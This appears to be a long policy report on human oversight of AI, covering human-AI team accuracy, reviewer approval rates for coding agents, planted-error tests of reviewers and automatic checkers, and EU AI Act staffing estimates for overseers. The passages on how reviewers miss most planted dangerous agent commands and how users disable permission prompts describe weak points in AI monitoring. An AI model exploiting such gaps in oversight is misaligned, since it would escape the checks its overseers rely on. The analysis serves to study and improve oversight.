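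The hotel result shows why detection rates alone can mislead. Out of 100 reviews, the AI got 27 wrong, and the person and the AI together got 31 wrong. If people corrected 8 of the AI's errors, they must also have changed 12 of its right answers to wrong ones. A company that recorded only the 8 corrections would think its overseers were doing useful work. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

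The evidence is mixed on whether newer AI, or more practice with it, has changed this. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, with 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People again did better with AI than without it, by 0.53, but the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 measurements, since few of the papers tested the AI alone. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers made small checks.

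Pairs did better where people and AI divided the work, though this is a correlation across very different experiments. Pooling many opinions also seems to help. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI models alone, because the two made different errors. But having several doctors check each case would increase the number of qualified people needed.

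### One person, many machines

The best-known published ratios of people to AI systems are for driverless taxis. The American company Cruise said in 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time. Those figures imply that an assistant is busy for between 30% of a shift (15 cars needing help 2% of the time) and 80% (20 cars needing it 4% of the time). Waymo, Google's sister company, told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, including those parked or charging, which is about one assistant for every 43 cars.

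These numbers cover only the people on duty at one time. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 383 full-time-equivalent staff, or one for every eight cars.

The assistants mostly respond to requests for help, so 43 is also not the number of cars that one person can watch. When a car's software can't find a way past a blocked lane, it sends a request, and an assistant looks at the scene and responds while the other cars drive themselves. The ratio therefore depends on how often the cars send requests. A car that misreads a situation without detecting any difficulty sends no request, so the assistant doesn't find out. Hiring software that referred only its uncertain cases to a recruiter could reach a similar ratio, with the same weakness, because the recruiter wouldn't see the applicants it wrongly rejected with high confidence.

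Most AI agents still work under closer supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate them. An agent that asks for permission at every risky step generates many requests. Claude Code's users answer dozens or hundreds of them a day, and Anthropic reports that they approve 97%.

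### What a 97% approval rate means

A high approval rate does not by itself show that a reviewer is careless. Most requests in ordinary programming are routine, so a reviewer ought to approve nearly all of them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are bad. A reviewer who reads everything and rejects exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 at random has the same approval rate but stops only about one of the bad requests, so the detection rate is 3% instead of 100%.

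The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting a task, so they can say no when a question is worth their time. But 62% of users have at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for a broad class of commands, which suggests that many find the questions a nuisance.

Experienced users appear to move from approving an AI agent's actions in advance (being "in the loop") to monitoring it and intervening when needed (being "on the loop"). According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's figures in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI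 agent autonomy in practice* (2026). An auditor who counted only approvals would therefore underestimate how much experienced users supervise the agent.

Planted errors measure the quality of review better than approval rates do, because the people running the test know in advance what the reviewer should reject. The 13.6% result in Anthropic's experiment is therefore much more worrying than the 97% approval rate. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused only six that the checker allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943, assuming they behaved the same way with the checker in place. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

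### When the AI is better than the specialist

Laws on oversight generally assume that a competent person will recognise a bad output. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that casts doubt on this assumption. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI models to propose diagnoses, order tests, debate the results and settle on an answer, much as a panel of doctors would. The physicians in the study worked through the same kind of simulated case, asking questions and ordering tests one step at a time.

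*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the AI system was right 83% of the time on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Park (2026), on the South Korean news site iNews24, adds that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without reference materials got 22% right.

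The physicians were generalists, and Park cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that a hospital would give such cases to specialists or a team. The study therefore doesn't show that the system beats the relevant specialist. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it also didn't establish any effect on patients. Microsoft has arranged a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Even so, the gap between the system and the physicians is wide enough to ask what a generalist could contribute by checking the system's answers.

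If the doctor's errors and the system's errors are unrelated, then in 100 hard cases the system is right and the doctor wrong in about 53, and the reverse is true in about six. A doctor who overruled the system at every disagreement would introduce nearly nine errors for every one corrected. The real ratio could well be worse, because cases the system gets wrong are probably hard for the doctor too.

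The doctor can still contribute, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease may know which blood test confirms it. The doctor may also know that the record omits a drug the patient takes, or that the patient won't accept the proposed operation. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals for oversight, in increasing order of difficulty. A person can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it to achieve better results than either would alone. When the system is far better at diagnosis, a generalist may still be able to take over and to detect some kinds of error. Better joint results seem unlikely on Vaccaro's evidence, at least where the doctor simply accepts or rejects a finished diagnosis.

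So "qualified" has to mean something narrower than "better than the AI at the same task", or in some fields there may soon be nobody to appoint. It could mean, for example, knowing which information the system lacked, which kinds of cases nobody has tested it on, and how to verify an answer independently. Knowledge of the field still helps a lot. In the programming experiment, beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small, with only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but choosing overseers for their familiarity with AI tools would probably be a mistake.

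### How many cases per reviewer?

The number of items one person can check in a year varies by a factor of more than 40, depending only on the time spent on each. One full-time reviewer can check about 8,900 items a year at 10.8 minutes each, the average time for a caught defect in the programming experiment. The same person could check roughly 390,000 at the pace of the exam exercise. Neither figure is a recommended caseload, because participants in the programming experiment fixed fewer than half of the hidden defects overall, and participants in the exam exercise themselves found it ineffective.

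Two AI systems can also need different amounts of review even when they are about equally accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For the imaginary employer with 100,000 applications and five minutes for each review, those shares would mean 2.0 FTE for the first system and 1.5 for the second. A staffing ratio based on the number of decisions, or on the software's accuracy, would give both systems the same number of reviewers.

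The difficulty of the errors also matters. In the programming experiment, participants from the same pool, using the same interface, resolved 75% of the hidden defects in one task and 8% in another. If a regulator set a caseload based on the first task, it would be badly wrong for the second.

The experiments support a few limits on how people should work. A reviewer shouldn't spend hours on a stream of nearly identical approvals, since performance can drop within half an hour or a few dozen requests. A caseload that leaves only seconds for each item is suspect unless the items are very simple. A reviewer who is much weaker than the AI shouldn't overrule it on instinct. The experiments don't establish how many cases a person can check properly in a day, because they lasted minutes or hours and mostly used volunteers, and none followed professional reviewers through months of ordinary work.

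An employer can measure how much AI work its own reviewers can check properly by adding known errors to that work and raising the workload until the reviewers miss too many. The employer has to decide how many missed errors to accept, and a hospital should accept fewer than a firm that sorts invoices. The result holds only for those reviewers and that version of the software. If the provider's next update removes the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones, the employer will have to repeat the test.

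## How many overseers do the laws imply?

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its *Impact Assessment* (2021) estimated that human oversight of one high-risk AI system would cost the company using it €5,000 to €8,000 a year. That is around a tenth of a full-time job, or 160 hours a year, which is about three hours a week.

One can estimate the EU total by multiplying this figure by the number of high-risk systems, or by starting instead from the number of decisions that people check or the number of positions that must be filled. The estimates range from about 1,500 FTE to hundreds of thousands, mainly because they assume very different amounts of human time per system.

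### A tenth of an employee

The price implies that a full-time employee costs €50,000 to €80,000 a year, which is believable. The Commission used wages from the information and communication sector, where personnel costs averaged €65,600 per employee in 2023, according to Eurostat's *Structural business statistics overview* (2025).

The 160 hours are harder to check. The Commission used a standard cost model, which multiplies the time an average firm needs for a task by an hourly wage. It based the times on a reference table from the Normenkontrollrat, a German government advisory body. The Act didn't exist yet, so nobody had timed people overseeing high-risk systems under it. The 0.1 FTE figure is therefore an assumption about an average system in an average firm.

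The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), which examines impact assessments before publication, rejected the first draft in December 2020. It approved the second draft but complained that the report "does not clearly justify the presented cost levels" and that it didn't give sources for them. It also asked the Commission to explain where its costs differed from those in the supporting study.

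The published version names its method and the supporting study, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues. But the cost estimates in the two can differ widely. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German start-ups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, cites the supporting study's estimate that a firm with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 on compliance for one product in the first year. The Commission expected suppliers to spend an average of €6,000 to €7,000 per system on compliance, plus the cost of any outside checks. The larger figure presumably includes company-wide systems that the smaller one leaves out, so they aren't strictly comparable.

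The estimate also depends on whether the 0.1 FTE applies to each AI application or to each user. A table from the draft, which the Board attached to its opinion, gives the €5,000 to €8,000 as a yearly cost "per application". The final text describes it as a cost to the user, which the Act now calls the deployer. If 500 employers buy the same ranking tool, they need a tenth of one full-time person between them at 0.1 FTE per application, but the equivalent of 50 full-time people at 0.1 FTE per user. The per-user reading makes more sense because each employer has its own applicants and has to appoint its own overseer.

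The Commission then left human oversight out of its estimate of the Act's total cost, which put compliance costs for high-risk systems at €100 million to €500 million. According to a note under the cost table, it did so because the user pays for oversight, not the supplier.

The missing total can be calculated from the Commission's other assumptions. It expected AI investment in the EU to reach at most €65 billion by 2025 and assumed that an average system costs €170,000 to develop, which implies about 382,000 systems. If 5% to 15% of them were high-risk and each had one user, they would need between 1,900 and 5,700 full-time-equivalent overseers, costing roughly €100 million to €460 million a year. Including oversight would have about doubled the estimated cost. Many systems have more than one user, which would raise these figures further.

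The Commission forecast staff numbers for the authorities that enforce the Act. The draft table gives 1 to 25 full-time equivalents (FTE) for each member state and 5 at EU level, so at most 680 for the whole EU. It expresses the oversight work that businesses do only in euros.

### How many firms use AI?

A per-system estimate of the overseers needed is the number of firms using AI, times the number of AI systems in each firm, times the share of those systems that are high-risk, times 0.1 full-time equivalent (FTE) per high-risk system.

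Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) counts about 1.5 million EU enterprises with at least ten people, based on its 2021 survey, and 83% of them have fewer than 50. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, which is about 300,000 of the 1.5 million.

The share of EU businesses that use AI is growing fast. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that it was 7.7% in 2021 and rose by 6.5 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. If it keeps rising at that latest pace, 33% of firms will use AI in 2027, when the duties for hiring and credit systems begin. Every estimate based on the number of systems would then be about two-thirds higher.

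A broader definition gives a much higher figure. In a Eurobarometer survey that the Commission published in October 2026, 42% of small, medium and mid-sized companies used AI or "algorithmic management", meaning digital systems that help managers organise work or judge performance (The Brussels Times, *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 2026). Some of these systems don't use AI at all, and most users called their use limited and experimental. Eurostat's 20% is therefore the safer starting point, though it may miss firms that don't think of their scheduling software as AI.

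Eurostat's AI survey also leaves out finance, healthcare, education and public administration, even though credit scoring, medical devices, exam marking and welfare decisions are among the main high-risk uses of AI. It does include many firms that are unlikely to need overseers. More than 60% of information and communication companies use AI, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's open data portal, but a software company doesn't deploy a high-risk system just because its staff use AI to write code.

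The missing sectors could change the total considerably. The EU had 2.4 million health and social work enterprises in 2023, most of them presumably small practices. If 1% of them used one high-risk system each, and each system needed 0.1 FTE of oversight, they would need 2,400 FTE in total.

There is less evidence on the number of systems per firm. In Eurostat's 2021 survey, 8% of firms used at least one type of AI technology, 3% used at least two and 2% used at least three. Firms that used AI therefore used at least about 1.6 types on average. But a firm can have several systems of the same type, such as one program that reads CVs and another that reads invoices, and firms have bought a lot of AI since 2021. The calculations below use assumed values of one, three and ten systems per firm.

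### What share of systems is high-risk?

The Commission estimated that "no more than 5% to 15%" of AI applications would be high-risk. It did so before legislators had decided which uses to list as high-risk, reasoning that the list would cover only exceptional circumstances.

In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German AI initiative appliedAI classed 18% of a sample of actual AI systems as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and couldn't decide about the other 40%. The high-risk share of the sample is therefore between 18% and 58%, and would reach 58% only if every doubtful system were high-risk. Many of the doubtful cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety. The study used the drafts then under negotiation, so the final Act may resolve some of these doubts.

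The 2026 study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe applied the final text of the Act. The institute collected descriptions of 2,451 AI uses from the websites and product materials of 628 German start-ups. A language model classified each use, and legal experts reviewed the results. The institute excluded 69 start-ups that it couldn't classify and counted 142 of the remaining 559, or 25.4%, as high-risk. It concluded that the Commission's range doesn't apply to German AI start-ups.

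But this percentage is a share of companies, while the Commission's is a share of applications. The researchers classified each start-up by its riskiest use, and the start-ups had 3.9 uses each on average. If every high-risk start-up had only one high-risk use, the share of uses that are high-risk would be about 6.5%, near the bottom of the Commission's range. If all their uses were high-risk, the share would be about 25%, assuming these start-ups had a typical number of uses. The study is therefore compatible with the Commission's estimate but doesn't confirm it.

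The study may also overstate the share because the researchers ignored the exemption in Article 6(3) for systems that pose no significant risk. Generative AI, which has spread fastest, was less often high-risk. Of the 111 start-ups building it, 14 (12.6%) fell into that class.

Estimating the number of overseers requires knowing what share of AI systems in use are high-risk, which none of these studies measures. The German study counts a start-up with one customer the same as one with a thousand. High-risk products were especially common in human resources, and nearly every firm has staff to manage. If hiring tools sell well, the high-risk share of systems in use could be much higher than the high-risk share of products.

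The same product can also be high-risk for one customer and not for another, so a list of products can't show how many overseers such software needs. The institute points out that shift-planning software may be low-risk if it relies on the expected number of shoppers, but can easily become high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual workers.

The table gives the FTE for 300,000 firms at 0.1 FTE per high-risk system.

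| High-risk share | 1 AI system per firm | 3 AI systems per firm | 10 AI systems per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,500 | 4,500 | 15,000 |
| 15% | 4,500 | 13,500 | 45,000 |
| 25.4% | 7,620 | 22,860 | 76,200 |
| 58% | 17,400 | 52,200 | 174,000 |

Surveys of how firms use AI offer a rough check on the table's figures. In 2021, 8% of AI-using firms used it for human resources or recruiting. If that share still holds, 24,000 firms do so now, and they would need 2,400 FTE for oversight if each had one high-risk system. That is more than the table's lowest figure, without counting other uses.

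The Eurobarometer survey leads to a much higher estimate. Of the companies using AI or algorithmic management, 36% used it to monitor performance and productivity. Applying the survey's results to all 1.5 million firms gives about 227,000 firms and 23,000 FTE. That is probably too many, because a program that tracks a machine's output isn't high-risk, unlike one that evaluates individual workers.

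A range of 5,000 to 25,000 FTE seems reasonable for the firms that Eurostat surveys, at the Commission's rate. The true figure is probably not at the bottom of the table, because many firms appear to use AI on their own staff. Demand will reach that level only gradually after December 2027 because of the exemption for older systems.

### Counting decisions instead

If people have to review individual decisions, the number of systems is a poor guide to the workload. Reviewing 100 million decisions at five minutes each takes about 5,200 full-time equivalent staff. Reviewing a 10% sample takes about 520.

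An estimate based on job applications can replace the round number. The EU business economy employed 162.2 million people in 2023. Suppose employers fill one in ten of those jobs each year, and 1.6% of the jobs filled are at firms that use AI for human resources (20% of firms use AI, and 8% of those use it for this purpose). Those firms would fill about 260,000 jobs a year and, at Greenhouse's average of 254 applicants per job, receive about 66 million applications. Spending five minutes reading each one would take about 3,430 FTE.

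Eurostat measured the workforce and the shares of firms. Its 8% figure dates from 2021 and includes firms that use AI for staff management but not to rank applicants. The hiring rate is an assumption. The figure of 254 applicants per job comes from one company's customers, and a typical European employer may get far fewer. At 50 applicants per job, the estimate falls to about 680 FTE. The estimate is just as likely to be too low, because large firms were more than four times as likely as small ones to use AI in 2021. The share of jobs at firms that use AI is therefore probably higher than the share of firms that use it.

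If employers reviewed applications only on request, 2% of the 66 million applicants asked for a review, and each review took fifteen minutes, the work would require about 206 full-time-equivalent staff.

Population size sets a rough ceiling on the work of reviewing decisions about people. If each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents were the subject of one high-risk decision a year, and each decision took five minutes to review, the work would require about 23,400 FTE. Three decisions per resident would require about 70,000. Both figures are small next to a workforce of 162 million. The difficulty would be finding people who know enough about lending, medicine or hiring to review a decision usefully in five minutes.

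### Counting seats

Some systems need a person on duty even when they make few decisions. For example, an electricity network operator may want someone to watch the software that balances supply overnight, even if nothing happens for hours.

Keeping one seat staffed around the clock takes about 5.5 full-time equivalents (FTE), allowing for ordinary holidays but not for handovers. With three shifts a day and a fifteen-minute overlap at each change, this rises to about 5.6 FTE. Limited attention adds much more than handovers do. If people can watch closely for only half of each shift and do other work for the rest, the same seat takes 11 FTE.

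The AI Act doesn't require a permanently staffed seat for every high-risk system. That would take an unrealistic number of people, about 739,000 FTE for 135,000 systems, assuming three AI systems per firm and a high-risk share of 15%. Oversight of a hiring tool can wait for working hours, and one seat can cover many systems. Waymo has remote assistants on duty day and night, but they work out to about 0.13 FTE per driverless car, close to the Commission's 0.1.

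The number of permanent seats is hard to guess, but even a small share of systems needing one would add substantially to the staff required. If 1% of the 135,000 systems each needed one, those 1,350 seats would require about 7,400 FTE. The other 99% of systems would require about 13,400 FTE at the Commission's rate.

### Six seconds per application

The Commission's figure leaves large users much less time per case than small ones. An employer with 100,000 applications a year and 0.1 FTE for oversight has 160 hours, or less than six seconds per application. At five minutes each, the overseer can read 1,920 applications, about 2% of the total.

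For an average employer, the same 160 hours may be nearly enough. Dividing the 66 million applications in the estimate above among 24,000 firms gives about 2,750 per firm. The overseer would have three and a half minutes for each application, and spending five minutes on each would take 0.14 FTE.

The estimates by system and by decision can agree or differ by a factor of 50, depending on how many decisions each system makes. If 100 million decisions come from 52,000 systems making 1,920 decisions each, both methods give 5,200 FTE. If the same decisions come from 1,000 systems making 100,000 each, the estimate by decision is still 5,200 FTE, but the estimate by system falls to 100. The Commission's rate per system is the same however many decisions a system makes, so the largest users get the least oversight per person affected.

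The number of decisions probably varies widely between systems. An employer filling ten jobs a year and a bank scoring a million loan applications would each count as one user of one system. Suppose 1% of the 135,000 high-risk systems make 100,000 decisions a year each, and a person spends five minutes on every decision. Overseeing those systems would take about 7,000 FTE, half as many as all the other systems combined. If 10% of systems worked at that volume, they would make 1.35 billion decisions a year, or three for every EU resident, and overseeing them would take about 70,000 FTE.

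Under the lenient reading of the AI Act, 0.1 FTE could be enough even for the bank, but it is far too little for any large user if a person has to look at each decision, as the strict reading requires. The Commission could estimate an average cost without choosing between these readings, but a company needs to choose one to plan its staffing.

### Which assumption matters most?

The table shows how much each assumption could change the total if the others stayed the same. The review share and minutes per review apply only to estimates by decision.

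| Assumption | Low | High | High divided by low | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms using AI | 20% | 42% | 2 | Surveys with different definitions |
| AI systems per firm | 1 | 10 | 10 | Assumed |
| High-risk share | 5% | 58% | 12 | An official estimate and a sample with many unclear cases |
| Minutes per review | 0.25 | 10.8 | 43 | Small experiments |
| FTE per high-risk system | 0.1 | 5.5 | 55 | The Commission's estimate and a permanently staffed seat |
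| Review share | 1% | 100% | 100 | Assumed |

The estimate depends far more on human time per system than on the number of systems, so better statistics on AI adoption would improve it only slightly. Researchers could learn more by asking a few hundred deployers how many hours their overseers work and how many cases they open. The answers would also show which reading of the Act companies have adopted.

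The review share has a 100-fold range because the AI Act sets no minimum. If an authority told employers to check one rejection in ten, demand for overseers would change more than if AI use doubled across Europe. The Commission could set such a rate in its pending guidance on Article 26.

Using the high value for every input, the per-system estimate comes to about 20 million full-time equivalents, or one in eight people working in the EU business economy. Companies would stop using the software before hiring that many overseers. An employee in information and communication costs €65,600 a year, so keeping one seat permanently staffed costs about €360,000 a year, more than twice what the Commission assumed an average system costs to develop. A firm would pay that for a system that runs a power station but not for one that sorts CVs. Demand for overseers therefore depends partly on their price.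 If regulators insist on expensive oversight, some firms will hire overseers, and others will give up the system or do only the oversight that an inspector is likely to check.

### New posts or extra duties?

Most of this work probably won't appear in job advertisements, because a company that needs three hours of oversight a week will give the task to somebody it already employs. In the Eurobarometer survey, companies described only 2% of their decisions as fully automated, and most said that people still made the decisions. If that is accurate, most future overseers already work for these companies. But companies may overstate the human role, since the British regulator's findings on hiring suggest that some employers count a glance at a score as a human decision.

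Requiring human review of every decision doesn't necessarily create new posts either. An employer with 100,000 applications and no ranking software needs 5.2 FTE to spend five minutes reading each one. If it buys the software but still has to read every application, it needs the same 5.2 FTE. The rule adds no work, but it removes the labour saving that made the software attractive. The Commission's cost model similarly assigns no extra cost to a company that already meets a requirement.

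New jobs are more likely where software does something that nobody did before, or where it runs after staff have gone home. A hospital that adds a warning system to a ward with nurses on duty all night may need no additional people, though the nurses will have less time for other work. A company that starts offering customers loans online around the clock may need to add a night shift. The available figures don't show how common either case is.

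For training, the number of people matters more than the number of FTE. At 0.1 FTE each, 135,000 high-risk systems need 13,500 FTE. But if every system has its own overseer, 135,000 people need to understand their system, or 270,000 if each has a deputy for holidays and sick leave. Using 13,500 full-time overseers instead would mean fewer people to train, but each would have to know ten systems, often at ten different companies. Small firms have the least choice. An employer with 20 staff may have one person who handles hiring, and when that person is on holiday, the software that ranks applicants either goes unused or runs without anyone competent to stop it.

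## How many qualified people are there, and will the supply last?

If each of the estimated 135,000 high-risk systems has its own overseer, about one in 1,200 people working in the EU business economy will need to understand such a system. Europe has enough people for that. But a hospital that is short of specialists can't use recruiters instead, and specialists who could oversee a system may not have time.

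Employers can draw on three pools: specialists who already do the work that AI now assists, AI governance and compliance staff, and general reviewers trained for a single task. There is no official count of people qualified to oversee AI. The available figures cover whole occupations, and only some people in those occupations could recognise a bad output.

### Specialists who already do the work

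The EU has about 1.8 million practising doctors, according to Eurostat. If each spent 1% of their working time, or 16 hours a year, overseeing AI, they would supply 18,000 FTE. That falls within the earlier estimate of 5,000 to 25,000 FTE for the firms in Eurostat's AI survey, which excludes healthcare.

Doctors don't have much time to spare. The OECD and the European Commission estimated that EU countries were short of about 1.2 million doctors, nurses and midwives in 2022, and more than a third of doctors were over 55. EU law requires at least five years of basic medical training and at least four more to become a gastroenterologist, so a student who starts in 2027 will qualify in 2036 at the earliest. A hospital can recruit from abroad sooner, but that only moves the shortage to the country the doctors leave.

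Hiring is an easier field to staff. The US alone had more than 900,000 human resources specialists in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which expects about 80,000 openings a year, mostly to replace people who leave. Entry usually requires a bachelor's degree, so this pool can grow within a few years if employers want it to.

### AI governance and compliance staff

AI governance staff write an organisation's rules for using AI, assess its risks and keep the records that regulators ask for. They often know the law and the system's documentation better than a recruiter or a doctor does, but they may not know whether a particular applicant or patient got the right result.

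Qualified people are hard to count because there is still no settled definition of who belongs to the AI governance profession. The IAPP, the main association for privacy professionals, published a framework in September 2026 to define the roles. Casovan's introduction to *AI Governance Skills Framework* still leaves open whether every organisation needs an AI governance manager.

The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, written with the governance software company Credo AI, has the most detailed figures. They come from a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries in spring 2024, before the AI Act entered into force. Of the organisations surveyed, 77% were working on AI governance, as were 30% of those that didn't yet use AI. These shares are probably too high for organisations in general, since people who answer an IAPP survey are likely to work in the field.

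The report gives two figures for the share of respondents who had trouble finding qualified AI professionals, 23.5% in the text and 31% in a chart. They may refer to different groups of respondents. Both are lower than the 49% who said their organisation lacked an understanding of AI and the technology behind it.

Many organisations give the work to their privacy staff. In the IAPP survey, 59% of privacy teams had gained responsibility for AI governance. Those teams now seem to be shrinking. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, found that the median privacy team fell from eight people in 2025 to five in 2026. Among respondents, 47% said technical roles were understaffed, 37% said legal and compliance roles were, and half expected a smaller budget within a year. Some of the drop in team size could be because different organisations answered each year. But if the figures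 are even roughly right, many companies are adding AI duties to teams that are losing people.

There is one vacancy in AI governance for every seven for people who build AI, according to Vanta's *The AI governance confidence gap* (2026). Vanta sells compliance software, so it benefits when companies worry about this gap. The ratio also covers only new recruitment, so it leaves out companies that retrain existing staff, such as a privacy lawyer, to do the work.

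Retraining can be quick. The IAPP advises candidates for its AI governance exam to study for at least 30 hours, which an experienced compliance officer could fit into a month of evenings. Among ISACA's respondents, 48% were already training staff from other departments to move into privacy roles. But according to the IAPP report, a governance professional should understand AI, have experience in risk and compliance, and be able to turn legislation into workable policies. A large company can split this work among several people, while a small one has to find somebody who can do it all.

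### Reviewers trained for one task

Employers can also train people without a professional background for one narrow job, such as checking that a face matches an identity document. This is potentially the largest pool and the quickest to train. Online platforms have hired thousands of moderators and put them to work after a few weeks. No vacancy figures exist for these reviewers as a group because they work under many job titles.

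How far cheaper reviewers can replace specialists depends on the task. In the programming experiment described earlier, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. If beginners missed defects independently of one another, it would take five of them to match one advanced programmer. But they would probably overlook many of the same subtle defects, so even five might not be enough. Hiring cheaper reviewers therefore may not save money, though this calculation is rough. In some cases the law rules them out anyway, as it does in California when health insurers refuse care on medical grounds.

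### Who else wants the same people?

AI companies pay specialists to write test questions, grade answers and correct mistakes. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 experts and paid them over $1.5 million a day, averaging more than $85 an hour. If it paid that much every day of the year, it was buying about 4,000 FTE of expert work. This one company's total is not far below the low end of the estimate for overseers in the EU firms that Eurostat surveys.

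Some of the people who do this work could still serve as overseers, since many do it part-time. A doctor who has graded hundreds of AI answers has also learned where the models go wrong, which most doctors have had no chance to do. A hospital might be glad to appoint that doctor as an overseer if it can match the pay.

Regulators need far fewer people. The European Commission forecasts at most 680 full-time equivalent staff across the EU. Demand for outside auditors is newer. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Reuters reported this month that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House accord of September 2026.

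Even if each of those six companies needed 50 auditors, which is a guess, the total would be only 300. These jobs need people who can test the most advanced models and judge a developer's safety measures, so they will hardly affect the supply of recruiters or loan officers. But they could make it harder for a lower-paying regulator or bank to hire one of the same few technical experts.

### The case for ample supply

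Automating a task frees the people who know how to do it. If the imaginary employer with 100,000 applications a year stops reading all of them and reads a 10% sample, it frees 4.7 FTE of experienced recruiters to investigate complaints, question odd scores and read applications outside the sample. They need to learn how the software works, but they already know hiring.

The GDPR is an encouraging precedent. Before it took effect, the IAPP predicted that Europe would need at least 28,000 data protection officers, who monitor an organisation's compliance with privacy law. A year after it took effect, the association estimated that about 500,000 organisations had registered one. Organisations met this much higher demand largely by training existing staff or sharing an outside officer. A law can therefore fill posts quickly, but the number of registrations doesn't measure how well the new officers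 did the work. Organisations with only nominal oversight would also have registered an officer.

AI could also enlarge the pool by helping less expert people do expert work. The economist David Autor, whom Catalini and colleagues cite, argues that AI can let workers with mid-level skills do tasks once reserved for an elite. A nurse with a good AI assistant might check some things that only a doctor can check now. But the nurse would be relying on one AI system to check another, which is risky if the two make the same mistakes.

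The weak market for office jobs should also make recruitment easier. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its pre-pandemic trend. If 1% of the people who would have held those jobs became overseers, there would be 15,000 of them.

Most of them probably couldn't do the reviews that need a specialist. The same report found that the gap comes mainly from people whom companies never hired. Someone who never got a first job in lending hasn't learned what a bad loan looks like. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), an essay on AI in office work, illustrates the knowledge that checking takes with a doctor who notices an invented drug dose and a lawyer who notices an invented court case. The essay also argues that organisations should keep this work in-house, because AI fails in ways that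 are hard to specify in a contract with an outside supplier. A recruiter who stays with the same employer after automation is therefore a much better candidate for oversight work than an unemployed graduate.

Employers may also have other uses for the time they save. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents a model in which people have to both tell an AI system what they want and check what it produces. Even if a computer could check every output perfectly, somebody would still have to specify each new piece of work, and that effort grows with the amount of work. The recruiters freed from reading applications might spend their time deciding what the software should look for. Or the company might dismiss four of them, since it probably bought the software to save their wages.

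### Why the supply might shrink

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that the number of people able to check AI's work will fall just as the need for them rises. Their model is theoretical, so its results follow from equations they chose, not from measurements.

It begins with the cost of having AI do a task:

*cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)*

Doubling computing power halves the cost of having a machine do a task, and doubling knowledge as well cuts it to a quarter. Knowledge includes public science and a company's private data. Since computing power and knowledge both keep growing, machines become cheaper than workers for more and more tasks.

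The second step is the cost of checking the result:

*cost to verify = the checker's pay × time until the truth is known ÷ the checker's experience*

A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was sound. Somebody remains responsible for the outcome during that time, so the model includes the wait in the cost even if nobody is working. The formula doesn't include computing power. Experts can often foresee the outcome, which lowers the cost, but they also charge more. If a person with twice the experience checks twice as fast and charges three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more.

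A company can safely automate a task when AI costs less than a worker and the company is willing to pay for a person to check the result. As the cost of using AI falls faster than the cost of checking its work, there are more tasks that AI can do cheaply but that cost more to check than companies are willing to pay. Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to automate those tasks anyway, because the companies keep the savings while other people bear much of the harm.

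The third step concerns future checkers. In the model, people become experts by combining education with practice, and they get most of their practice from routine work in junior jobs. Automation removes that work, which Catalini and colleagues call the "missing junior loop". The model multiplies education and practice together, so no amount of education would produce an expert without any practice. If the two carried equal weight and practice fell by three quarters, the flow of new expertise would halve, and restoring it would take four times as much education.

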